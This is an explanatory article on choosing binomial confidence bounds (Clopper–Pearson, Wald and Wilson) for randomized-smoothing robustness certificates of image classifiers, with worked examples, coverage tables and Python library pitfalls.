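# Binomial confidence bounds for certifying randomized-smoothing classifiers

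## Where does a binomial bound enter a robustness certificate?

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that a classifier's answer will not change when its input is altered slightly. An attacker can usually find a change to a photograph, too small for a person to notice, that makes a neural network assign it to a different class. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Many defences work only until somebody designs a better attack, but a certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated distance of the input. Randomized smoothing is a popular way to get such proofs because it requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings, so it scales to large networks.

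The proof depends on a probability that nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network. Users therefore estimate it by running the network on many randomly disturbed copies of the input and counting the results. They then use the count to calculate a binomial confidence bound, a number that the true probability is very unlikely to fall below. The choice among the several bounds in use matters because one that is lower than necessary shrinks the guarantee, while one that is too high can make it false.

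### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Start with an ordinary model f that takes an input x (an image, say, stored as a long list of numbers) and returns one class. This is the base classifier. Now add to every number in x an independent random amount from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level, and run f on the result. With fresh noise each time, f will sometimes return one class and sometimes another. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f outputs most often:

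g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Write p_A for the probability of that class, the top-class probability. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p_A is above 1/2, then g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. R is the certified radius, measured as straight-line distance between inputs. A change of length 1.0 could alter a single pixel by 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

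The formula comes from a worst-case argument. If an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves too, and class A may lose probability. The loss depends on f, but we know only p_A, so we have to allow for the worst f consistent with it. The ratio of the new cloud's density to the old one's at any point z depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, the worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with class A on the near side and another class beyond. For class A to have probability p_A at x, this boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the input by ‖δ‖ towards the boundary reduces class A's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above 1/2 exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

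This radius is the largest that can be certified from p_A alone, because for any longer shift there is a base classifier with the same p_A whose smoothed class changes. The true safe distance is often larger for real networks, whose boundaries are not flat, but proving this requires more information about f. The remaining choice is how to compute a safe value for p_A from noise samples.

A certificate also doesn't show that the certified class is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an input an attacker has already altered can receive a valid certificate for the wrong class.

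### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues named their procedure CERTIFY. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most widely used in the literature. With its default settings, it runs as follows.

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of x, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the top class.
2. Run it on n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies, and count the number k that receive the guessed class.
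3. Compute from k, n and the failure probability α a lower confidence bound L on the guessed class's true probability. (The default is the Clopper–Pearson bound.)
4. If L is above 1/2, return the guessed class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

The binomial bound, L, enters at step 3. If L does not exceed the true probability, the radius computed from it is no larger than the true probability would justify, because Φ⁻¹ is increasing.

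The threshold is 1/2 because a class with more than half the probability must be the top class, however the rest is divided. The radius formula assumes the worst case, in which all the remaining probability belongs to one other class; a separate bound for the second class can sometimes give a larger radius. The first sample can be small because, as Cohen and colleagues observed, base classifiers tend to put most of their weight on one class. A wrong guess from this sample does not invalidate the guarantee. L is then a bound for the wrongly guessed class, whose probability is normally below 1/2, so CERTIFY almost always abstains.

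Step 2 takes nearly all of the computing time. In 2019 the whole procedure took 110 seconds for one image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a 50-layer network as the base classifier. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) still describes the small first sample and large second one as typical, with 10,000 to 100,000 network runs per input. Computing a sharper bound from the same count adds almost nothing to the computing time.

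The running example uses the default n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, with σ = 1, so the radius is Φ⁻¹(L). For any other noise level, it is σΦ⁻¹(L). If k = 99,000 copies receive the guessed class, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives L ≈ 0.9890 and a radius of 2.29. Using the raw share, 0.99, would give a radius of 2.33, but a raw share exceeds the true probability about half the time, so about half of such radii would be unsupported. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the certified radius is only about 3.8, because no finite sample can establish that p_A equals 1.

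### What a failure probability of 0.001 means

A lower confidence bound with failure probability α is a rule that turns the count into a number L that exceeds the true probability p with chance at most α. This must hold for every p between 0 and 1, because p is unknown. The rule's coverage at a given p is the actual chance that L is no greater than p. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, bases his definition of a confidence interval on the same requirement that coverage be at least 1 − α at every p.

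Many useless rules meet this coverage requirement. For example, a rule that always returns L = 0 has coverage 1 but never certifies anything. A bound whose coverage is above 1 − α is conservative. It is wrong less often than the user has agreed to accept, but the extra coverage comes with a lower L and therefore a smaller radius.

The chance in these definitions is over repeated runs of CERTIFY on the same input and base classifier, with new noise each time. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with α = 0.001, a run has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning a false certificate. This bound applies to each input separately, whatever the network and wherever the input came from.

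The 99.9% confidence level is not the probability that a particular finished certificate is true. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes the procedure, which is random, from the interval it has produced, which is fixed. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, the frequency with which a finished interval is right is either 100% or 0%. Assigning a probability to a finished certificate would require a prior distribution for p_A, which describes how plausible each value was before the sampling, and CERTIFY uses none.

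α limits false certificates as a share of all runs, including abstentions, but not as a share of the certificates returned. That second share can reach 100%. Suppose there are only two classes, and the first 100 samples happen to favour a class whose true probability is just under 1/2. The smoothed classifier returns the other class. With α = 0.001, CERTIFY will correctly abstain in at least 99.9% of such runs, but every certificate it does return will be false.

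α bounds the failure probability for each image separately, not for a whole test set. With α = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images can produce up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that converts the share of certified images into a lower bound on the true share. At these settings, it lowers the share by only a fraction of a percentage point.

### When the count is binomial

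Binomial confidence bounds assume that k is the number of successes in n independent trials that all have the same chance of success. Whether this assumption holds depends on how the user collects the samples.

The user must fix n in advance. Someone who checks the radius after 10,000 samples and continues only if it is disappointing has several chances of getting an overestimate, and each one can add up to α to the total risk. The same applies to someone who finds after 100,000 samples that more would have helped. Voráček notes that this person has already used up the failure probability and cannot run a second test.

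The draws must be independent, with fresh noise of the same level σ for every copy. A weak or compromised random-number generator breaks this condition unnoticed. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered one bit in every 64 inside a generator. This distorted the measured robustness by a factor of up to 81, yet the generator still passed the official US randomness tests.

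The class must be guessed from separate samples, not the ones used to compute the bound. Suppose two classes each have probability exactly 1/2. For either class, if it is named beforehand, the bound exceeds 1/2 with probability at most 0.001. The bound cannot exceed 1/2 for both classes in one run, because their counts add up to n. A user who computes the bound for whichever class won the same 100,000 votes will therefore overshoot with probability up to 0.002, twice the stated rate. The winner's count is the larger of two counts, which is not binomial. The problem disappears when one class clearly dominates, because the same class wins practically every time, but the user does not know in advance for which inputs this holds. Drawing 100 extra samples adds only a thousandth to the computation. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies the image fingerprints that software uses to recognise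 known pictures, follows the same two-sample scheme and describes it as standard.

Every draw must also stay in the total, including noisy copies that a system discards because the model is unsure about them. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that dividing the votes by the number of copies kept estimates the wrong probability. If a filter discards 90% of copies and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes, its share of those votes is 0.9, but the chance that a noisy copy is both kept and assigned to that class is 0.09. The proof of the radius uses 0.09, because the fraction of copies kept changes as the input moves. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, using shares of the kept copies gives a radius of 0.19 around a point only 0.1 away from a change of class. The paper proves an exception for filters that keep a convex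 region, one with no dents or gaps. Counting each discarded copy as a vote against the guessed class keeps the certificate valid, though CERTIFY would abstain if the filter discarded 90% of copies.

### Why small errors matter most near 1

An error in L does not carry over evenly into the radius. The slope of the radius formula is

dR/dp = σ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. As p approaches 1, Φ⁻¹(p) moves out into the tail of the curve, φ falls towards zero, and the slope grows without limit. In the running example it takes these values:

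| True probability p | Radius Φ⁻¹(p) | Slope | Radius lost if L is 0.0001 below p | Radius equivalent of one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.6 | 0.0003 | 0.004 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 37.5 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 0.9999 | 3.72 | 2,526 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The last column accounts for k/n being a more precise estimate when p is near 1. The standard error of k/n, its typical distance from the true probability p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). It falls about fiftyfold, from about 0.0015 at p = 0.6 to about 0.00003 at p = 0.9999. But the slope rises almost a thousandfold over the same range, so ordinary sampling error still reduces the radius about twenty times as much at p = 0.9999 as at p = 0.6.

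Sun and colleagues calculated that, with the same n and α, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0, as much as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. They were criticising the use of average certified radius to rank models, because it rewards further gains on inputs that are already easy. The same arithmetic applies to the choice of binomial bound. If two formulas give bounds that differ by 0.0001, the certificates are practically the same for an input at p = 0.6, but at p = 0.9999 the radius changes by about a twentieth.

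## How does the Clopper–Pearson bound work, and how conservative is it?

CERTIFY's default bound comes from a 1934 paper by C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson. Textbooks and software often call it the "exact" bound because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. The name causes some confusion because the bound's coverage is usually above 1 − α, and for some values of p it is 1.

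### Ruling out values of p

The bound is the result of testing every possible value of p against the count. Suppose k noisy copies out of n received the guessed class. Take a candidate value p and ask how likely a count of k or more would be if p were the true probability. Write this as P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k), where Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability p. If the answer is α or less, the count is too high to be plausible under that candidate, and the test rules it out. The lower confidence bound is the point at which candidates stop being ruled out:

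L(k) = the smallest p at which P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k) rises above α

Strictly, L is the boundary value, where the probability equals α. If k = 0, no candidate is ruled out and L is 0.

In the running example with k = 99,000, a candidate of 0.9889 gives a count at least this high with probability about 0.0004, so the test rejects it. For a candidate of 0.9891, the probability is about 0.003, which is above α = 0.001, so the test does not reject it. The boundary is 0.98899, which gives the radius of 2.29 quoted earlier.

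Raising p always makes high counts more likely, so the test rules out every value below L and none above it. L therefore exceeds the true probability p exactly when the test wrongly rules out p. This happens when the count is at least c, where c is the smallest count for which P(Bin(n, p) ≥ c) is below α. So for every p, the probability that L exceeds p is below α, which makes the bound valid.

### The formula in code

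Nobody needs to search through candidates one by one, because the boundary has a closed form. Imagine that each of the n trials draws a random number evenly between 0 and 1 and counts as a success if the number is at most p. There are at least k successes exactly when the k-th smallest of the n numbers is at most p. The k-th smallest number follows a known distribution, the beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k) is therefore the probability that a beta variable is at most p, and setting it equal to α gives

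L(k) = the α-quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

In Python this is `beta.ppf(alpha, k, n - k + 1)`.

Rossi, Hnich and colleagues (2011), in *Confidence-based Reasoning in Stochastic Constraint Programming*, write the same bound as 1 minus a quantile of the mirrored distribution, Beta(n − k + 1, k). Their α is the confidence level, 0.999 here, not the failure probability. Copying 0.999 into the Python line above gives a number that exceeds the true probability in nearly every run.

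A more common trap is that many routines return a two-sided interval. Clopper and Pearson's own interval, as *Exact Confidence Bounds in Discrete Models* (2021) describes it, combines a lower and an upper bound, each with failure probability α/2. A certificate needs only the lower one, so the user has to ask the two-sided routine for 2α and throw away the upper end. Cohen and colleagues do this correctly, with a function from the Python library statsmodels:

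`proportion_confint(k, n, alpha=2*alpha, method="beta")[0]`

The `[0]` selects the lower end of the interval. The `method` setting also matters because the default is a normal approximation. According to the statsmodels documentation, the "beta" method puts half of alpha in each tail even when the count is unanimous, so the doubled alpha is correct for every count.

Forgetting to double α is safe, but it halves the failure probability to 0.0005 and so slightly reduces the radius, from 2.290 to 2.288 at k = 99,000 and from 3.81 to 3.79 at a unanimous count. Doubling α when the software doesn't halve it invalidates the guarantee, and newer software has made this mistake easier to commit. Release 0.14.4 of statsmodels has no one-sided option, so doubling α is the only way to get the correct bound from it. The current version of Perktold's *Source code for statsmodels.stats.proportion* (2013)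 has one, and it halves alpha only in the two-sided case. A user who switches on the one-sided option but leaves the old `2*alpha` in place gets a bound with failure probability 0.002. At a unanimous count the radius is then 3.84, which is more than the data support at the stated α.

The Python libraries statsmodels and SciPy use opposite names for the option that returns a lower bound. In statsmodels it is "smaller", and "larger" sets the lower end to 0. In SciPy's *binomtest* it is "greater", and the default is two-sided. A quick check for any routine is to give it a unanimous count, for which the lower bound should be α^(1/n).

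### The smallest example: two noisy copies

Voráček illustrates the bound's conservatism with an example small enough to work out by hand, n = 2 and α = 0.05. The count can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are three possible bounds.

- For k = 0, L = 0.
- For k = 1, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.05 gives L = 1 − √0.95 ≈ 0.0253.
- For k = 2, the probability of two successes is p². Setting this to 0.05 gives L = √0.05 ≈ 0.2236.

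The coverage at a given p depends on where p lies relative to the three bounds:

| True probability p | Counts whose bound is too high | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.0253 | 1 and 2 | (1 − p)², falling from 1 to 0.95 |
| from 0.0253 to just below 0.2236 | 2 | 1 − p², falling from 0.9994 to 0.95 |
| 0.2236 and above | none | 1 |

At p = 0.1, only a count of 2 leads to an error. It has probability 0.01, so the coverage is 0.99 and the bound is wrong five times less often than the user agreed to accept. As p approaches 0.2236 from below, the coverage falls to 0.95. At 0.2236 it jumps to 1, because no possible count produces a bound above that value. (Voráček gives the coverage at 0.224 as 0.95. That is the limit from just below √0.05, and 0.224 is √0.05 rounded up.)

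### Why the coverage is a saw-tooth

Coverage plotted against p has a sawtooth shape, in this example and for every n. Between two neighbouring values of L, the same high counts cause errors. These counts become more likely as p rises, so the coverage falls towards 1 − α. When p reaches the next value of L, one count stops causing errors, and the coverage jumps up by the probability of that count before falling again.

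With n trials there are only n + 1 possible counts, and so only n + 1 possible bounds. As Voráček points out, the coverage can therefore equal 1 − α for at most n + 1 values of p. At every other p it must be higher, because the guarantee requires coverage of at least 1 − α for all p. "Exact" thus means that the lowest coverage over all p is 1 − α, with no approximation error.

Other deterministic methods also fail to give exactly the requested coverage. TRI-ML, the machine-learning group of the Toyota Research Institute, reviewed the intervals in a dozen software packages and found none that reliably provides it. Some fall below it for certain values of p, and the rest exceed it. TRI-ML's own package gets exact coverage by adding a random draw to the count.

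### The unanimous count and the ceiling on the radius

The last row of the table, where the coverage is 1, is the one that matters most for certification, because good base classifiers often have p_A close to 1. If all n copies receive the guessed class, the probability in the test is simply pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = α gives the bound for a unanimous count:

L(n) = α^(1/n)

The lower bound L is largest when all n samples are successes, where it equals α^(1/n). If the true probability p is at least α^(1/n), L can never exceed p, so the coverage is 1 and the allowed failure probability α goes unused. At n = 100 and α = 0.001, this applies to every p above about 0.93. For large n, α^(1/n) is approximately 1 − ln(1/α)/n, or 1 − 6.9/n at α = 0.001, so even after n successes the user must allow for a true error rate of about 7/n.

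The largest possible certified radius follows directly. For σ = 1 and α = 0.001:

| Noise samples n | Largest bound α^(1/n) | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35 |

With fewer than ten samples, CERTIFY always abstains, since even a unanimous count leaves L below 1/2. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the largest certifiable radius than the one before. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, which is the same order of magnitude as Cohen and colleagues' estimate of roughly 10⁵, but 100,000 samples reach only 3.81σ. A radius of 5σ would take 24 million.

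Changing α has a much smaller effect. In the running example, allowing ten times as many false certificates (α = 0.01) raises the ceiling from 3.81 to 3.91, and allowing a tenth as many (α = 0.0001) lowers it to 3.74.

The ceiling doesn't depend on how robust the classifier is. Cohen and colleagues consider a base classifier that returns the same class for every input. No perturbation can change the smoothed classifier's prediction, so the true safe distance is infinite, but CERTIFY with the default settings still returns 3.81σ.

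Researchers usually report results as a curve of certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. These curves decline gradually as r grows, then drop abruptly to zero. Cohen and colleagues attribute the drop to the ceiling, and their results fit this explanation closely. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1.91, and certified accuracy on ImageNet was 29% at r = 1.5 and zero at r = 2.0. With σ = 0.25, the ceiling is 0.95, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was 25% at r = 0.75 and zero at r = 1.0.

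The height of the final drop is the share of test images classified correctly with a unanimous count. These images all receive the same radius, whether their true p_A is 0.9999 or 1. A certified accuracy of zero beyond the ceiling is therefore not evidence that the classifier is weak at that distance. The ceiling also affects comparisons between noise levels. On CIFAR-10 at r = 1.0, the σ = 0.5 classifier had a certified accuracy of 22% and the σ = 0.25 classifier had zero, but no classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25 could have scored above zero there with 100,000 samples.

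Just below the ceiling, the possible radii are widely spaced:

| Copies that received another class | Bound L | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999931 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 0.999908 | 3.74 |
| 2 | 0.999888 | 3.69 |
| 3 | 0.999869 | 3.65 |
| 10 | 0.999759 | 3.49 |

A single dissenting copy out of 100,000 costs 0.07 of radius. At k = 99,000, one more dissenting copy costs only about 0.0004.

### In what sense no deterministic bound is better

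Among deterministic rules whose lower bound never decreases as the count rises and whose coverage is at least 1 − α at every p, none can use the spare coverage to improve on Clopper–Pearson. For every count k, the Clopper–Pearson bound is at least as high as the bound from any of these rules.

To prove this, suppose that another rule gives a higher bound than Clopper–Pearson for some count k, and let p be a value between the two bounds. Since p is above the Clopper–Pearson bound, a count of k or more has probability greater than α. The other rule's bound exceeds p for all of these counts, because its bounds never decrease as the count rises. Its bound therefore exceeds p with probability greater than α, which contradicts the coverage requirement.

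Statisticians call this property Buehler optimality. The *Letter to the Editor* (2012) defines it for upper bounds as the smallest nondecreasing function whose lowest coverage is 1 − α. The definition for lower bounds mirrors this one. According to *On construction of the smallest one-sided confidence interval* (2010), Bol'shev in 1965 and Wang in 2006 independently derived the smallest one-sided interval for a single proportion. "Smallest" means that, for every count, the interval from L to 1 lies inside every competing interval.

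Voráček states the result more simply, saying that Clopper–Pearson intervals are the shortest deterministic ones. But the result also needs the condition that bounds never decrease as the count rises, as the n = 2 example shows. A rule that returns 0 for no successes, 0.0256 for one and 0.0253 for two also has coverage of at least 0.95 for every success probability. Its bound for one success is slightly higher than Clopper–Pearson's 0.0253, but its bound for two is only 0.0253, compared with Clopper–Pearson's 0.2236. Nobody would want to use this rule, because a second vote for the class lowers the bound.

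The condition isn't necessary at the unanimous count. If a deterministic rule returned a bound above α^(1/n) there, some p would lie between α^(1/n) and that bound. At that p, a unanimous count has probability pⁿ > α, and the rule is wrong whenever it occurs, so the rule isn't valid. The ceiling of 3.81σ and the drop at the end of the curves therefore apply to every valid deterministic bound based on the count. Only more samples, a larger α or added randomness can raise the ceiling.

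Statisticians have also found shorter two-sided intervals than Clopper and Pearson's. *Exact Confidence Bounds in Discrete Models* discusses one family, due to Sterne, which need not split the failure probability equally between the two ends. These intervals don't help with certification, which already assigns all of α to the lower end.

Both validity and optimality depend on every trial having the same success probability. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (2014) and *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (2022) study bounds on the average when the probabilities differ. Both conclude that the Clopper–Pearson bound is then no longer strictly valid. For example, suppose n = 2, one trial succeeds with probability 0.0506, and the other never does, so the average is 0.0253. A count of one gives a lower bound of 0.02532, which is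 above the average, and this happens 5.06% of the time, more than the permitted 5%. The bound for n successes in n trials remains valid, because the product of n probabilities is never greater than the n-th power of their average. CERTIFY avoids the problem as long as the network and the noise level stay fixed throughout the sampling.

### How the slack shrinks as n grows

The jumps in coverage get smaller as n grows, because each individual count becomes less probable. At n = 100 and p near 0.6, a single count can account for about half of the permitted failure probability, so the actual failure rate swings between about 0.0005 and 0.001. At n = 100,000 the swing depends heavily on p:

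| True probability p | Actual failure rate in that part of the saw-tooth |
|---|---|
| near 0.6 | 0.00098 to 0.001 |
| near 0.99 | 0.00089 to 0.001 |
| near 0.9999 | 0.00016 to 0.001 |
| above 0.999931 | 0 |

The slack depends more on the expected number of dissenting copies, n(1 − p), than on n itself. With n = 100,000, about 1,000 copies dissent at p = 0.99, and the distribution of the count is almost smooth. At p = 0.9999 about ten dissent, so a change of one makes a large difference.

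*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) measures this slack in extra samples. Guaranteeing coverage of at least 1 − α at every p requires a larger n to get a bound equally close to p, and the paper derives formulas for the increase. A normal approximation gives a rough idea of its size. The Clopper–Pearson bound lies about half a count, or 1/(2n), below a bound whose coverage only averages 1 − α over neighbouring values of p. Making up for this takes about 1/d extra samples, where d is the bound's typical distance below p. At p = 0.6, that is about 7 extra samples for n = 100, an increase of 7%, and about 210 for n = 100,000, an increase of 0.2%. At p = 0.99 and n = 100,000, it is about 1,000, an increase of 1%.

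Half a count changes the radius by about 0.0002 at p = 0.99 and by about 0.01 at p = 0.9999. At p = 0.99, the true probability gives a radius of 2.33, while the typical certified radius is 2.29. Nearly all of this larger gap comes from requiring 99.9% confidence with a finite sample, which no valid bound can avoid. The half-count comparison breaks down above p = 0.999931, where the bound is never wrong and the whole failure probability α goes unused. Taking more samples narrows this region in proportion to 1/n, but an input whose noisy copies all receive the same class stays inside it however large n becomes.

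## Are the Wilson and normal approximations safe for certification?

The normal approximation, which introductory statistics courses usually teach because it is simpler than Clopper–Pearson, is unsafe for certification. Many statisticians recommend a refinement of it, the Wilson interval, because it is shorter than the Clopper–Pearson interval. The Wilson bound is safe at CERTIFY's usual settings when p is high, but it gives smaller radii there than Clopper–Pearson. When p is closer to 1/2, its failure probability can slightly exceed the agreed limit.

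### The normal bound and the infinite radius

By the central limit theorem, the share p̂ = k/n is approximately normally distributed around p when n is large, with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). With probability about 1 − α, it therefore lies at most z standard deviations above p, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), or 3.09 at α = 0.001. Turning this round, p is at least p̂ minus z standard deviations. The standard deviation depends on the unknown p, and the simplest remedy is to use p̂ in its place:

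L = p̂ − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This is the Wald bound. At k = 99,000 it gives 0.98903, against 0.98899 from Clopper–Pearson, and both lead to a radius of 2.29.

The normal approximation fails when every noisy sample of an image gets the same label. Then p̂ = 1, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the lower bound L is 1, so the certified radius, Φ⁻¹(1), is infinite. One such image in a test set makes the average certified radius infinite too. The mistake is easy to make because the normal approximation is the default in statsmodels.

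Handling unanimous counts separately would not make the Wald bound safe. Suppose p = 0.9999, so that the classifier assigns a class other than the top one to about ten of the 100,000 copies on average. The Wald bound exceeds p when there are three or fewer such copies, which happens in 1.0% of runs, ten times the allowed rate of 0.1%. Nearly all of these errors come from runs with one, two or three such copies. The top-class count in these runs is unusually high, which makes the estimated standard deviation too small.

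Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that a larger sample does not reliably fix this. They studied the two-sided 95% Wald interval at p = 0.005, which is equivalent to p = 0.995 with successes and failures swapped. As n grows, coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at n = 591, then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. Coverage drops because, after the swap, the lower bound for a sample with one failure now exceeds the true p of 0.995, and such a sample has a probability of about 15%.

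Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues object that nobody can check this condition without knowing p. Even when it holds, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval can fall to 87.5% or lower with the threshold of 5, and to 92.6% or lower with 10, however large n is. Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion*, counted errors at each end of the interval separately and found the Wald interval still badly unbalanced with 32 expected events. The error rate of its lower bound approaches 100% as p approaches 1, and good base classifiers have p close to 1.

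### Keeping p in the standard deviation

The Wilson bound avoids the zero variance by not replacing p with p̂. Like Clopper–Pearson, it tests every candidate p against the count, but with a normal approximation known as the score test. The test rules out a candidate if

(p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n) > z

The standard deviation here is the one that the candidate itself implies. To find the boundary, replace the inequality with an equals sign and square both sides. This gives a quadratic equation in p, whose smaller root is the lower bound:

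L = [k + z²/2 − z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

When all n samples agree, the Wilson lower bound L simplifies to n/(n + z²). In the running example, z² is 9.55 and L is 0.999905, so the radius is finite. Its value is 3.73, smaller than the Clopper–Pearson radius of 3.81.

The chance that each bound exceeds the true probability, with n = 100,000 and an agreed rate of 0.001, is approximately:

| True probability p | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
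|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00102 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
| 0.99 | 0.0014 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9999 | 0.010 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.99999 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

At high p the two approximations err in opposite directions. Wald fails far too often, while Wilson fails even less often than Clopper–Pearson.

### Why a good two-sided interval can be a poor lower bound

The Wilson interval is well regarded for its two-sided coverage averaged over many values of p, and Brown and colleagues recommended it for small samples on this basis. Certification uses only the lower bound, mostly at high p. Average two-sided coverage is a poor guide to how the lower bound performs there, because the errors at the two ends of the interval partly cancel.

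The cause is skewness. When p is above 1/2, the distribution of the count has a long tail towards low values and a short one towards high values, because the count cannot exceed n. The normal curve has equal tails, so it overstates the chance of a very high count. A lower bound fails only when the count is too high, so the Wilson lower bound tends to fail less often than α when p is above 1/2 and more often when p is below 1/2. The reverse is true of the upper bound.

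A standard correction to the central limit theorem, the Edgeworth expansion, gives the size of the effect. With s = √(np(1 − p)) for the standard deviation of the count, the failure rate of the Wilson lower bound is approximately

α − (2p − 1)(z² − 1)φ(z)/(6s), plus or minus up to φ(z)/(2s)

The middle term comes from skewness, and the last term is the saw-tooth. The skewness term is zero at p = 1/2, so near there the saw-tooth puts the failure rate above α for some values of p and below it for others. As p rises, the skewness term lowers the failure rate. Even the peaks of the saw-tooth are below α once 2p − 1 is greater than 3/(z² − 1), which at α = 0.001 means once p is above about 0.675.

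The same threshold follows from comparing the bounds themselves. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* gives an expansion of the Clopper–Pearson bound in powers of 1/√n. Subtracting the corresponding expansion of the Wilson bound leaves

Clopper–Pearson − Wilson ≈ [(p̂ − 1/2)z² − 1 − p̂] / (3n)

In the running example, this is positive when more than about 67.5% of copies receive the guessed class. Wilson is then lower than Clopper–Pearson, so it is valid but gives a smaller radius. Below that share, Wilson is higher than Clopper–Pearson. It cannot be valid there, because no valid bound that increases with the count ever exceeds Clopper–Pearson.

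The violation is small. Near p = 0.6, the failure rate peaks at about 0.001005 with 100,000 samples and about 0.00104 with 1,000. But accepting it has no benefit, because the radius at p = 0.6 changes only in the sixth decimal place, and at high p, where the choice of bound visibly affects the radius, Wilson gives the smaller one.

Whether the Wilson bound is safe at high p also depends on α. For large n, its value at a unanimous count is about 1 − z²/n, while Clopper–Pearson's is about 1 − ln(1/α)/n. At α = 0.001, z² is 9.55 and ln(1/α) is 6.91, so the Wilson bound is lower. At α = 0.05, z² is 2.71 and ln(1/α) is 3.00, so the Wilson bound is higher. It is then too high to keep the error rate at 5%, and for some values of p it exceeds p in up to 6.7% of runs. Users who raise α to save samples therefore cannot assume that the Wilson bound remains conservative.

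### What the one-sided coverage studies found

Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, plotted the coverage of one-sided 97.5% upper bounds for every p at n = 20. The Wilson upper bound was a little conservative at small p, but its coverage fell well short of 97.5% for p near 1. Swapping successes and failures turns an upper bound at p into a lower bound at 1 − p, so the Wilson lower bound is a little conservative near p = 1 and its coverage falls well short near p = 0. Garthwaite and colleagues note that researchers more often plot two-sided coverage, which makes the Wilson method look better.

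Average coverage hides this pattern. In the same setting, leaving out the values of p where a bound can never fail, the one-sided Wilson bound's coverage averaged 97.2%, closer to the stated 97.5% than Clopper–Pearson's 98.6% or Wald's 92.3%. But at individual values of p, Wilson's coverage was typically further from 97.5% than that of Clopper–Pearson, the method it is supposed to improve on. The root mean square error was 1.6 percentage points for Wilson and 1.3 for Clopper–Pearson.

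Even near p = 1, Wilson wasn't conservative everywhere at these settings. From the limits that Garthwaite and colleagues list, its lower bound for 20 successes out of 20 is 0.839, while Clopper–Pearson's is 0.832. If p is just below 0.839, 20 successes out of 20 have a probability of about 3%, so Wilson's bound exceeds p more often than the allowed 2.5%.

Brown and colleagues also warned that although the discreteness of the count causes most of the coverage error in two-sided intervals, skewness can cause a larger error in one-sided intervals. By the formula above, at α = 0.001 and p near 1, the skewness term is almost three times the largest saw-tooth term. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* excludes the one-sided Wald and Wilson bounds from its comparison because of their "very poor performance", citing a 2005 study by Cai.

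The best-known failures of the Wilson interval are the narrow dips in coverage that Brown and colleagues found when p is close to 0 or 1. At p = 0.1765/n, for example, a nominal 95% interval has a coverage of only about 84% for large n. The dips near p = 0 come from the lower bound, and those near p = 1 from the upper bound. CERTIFY uses only the lower bound and abstains unless that bound is above 1/2, so neither set of dips can lead to a false certificate.

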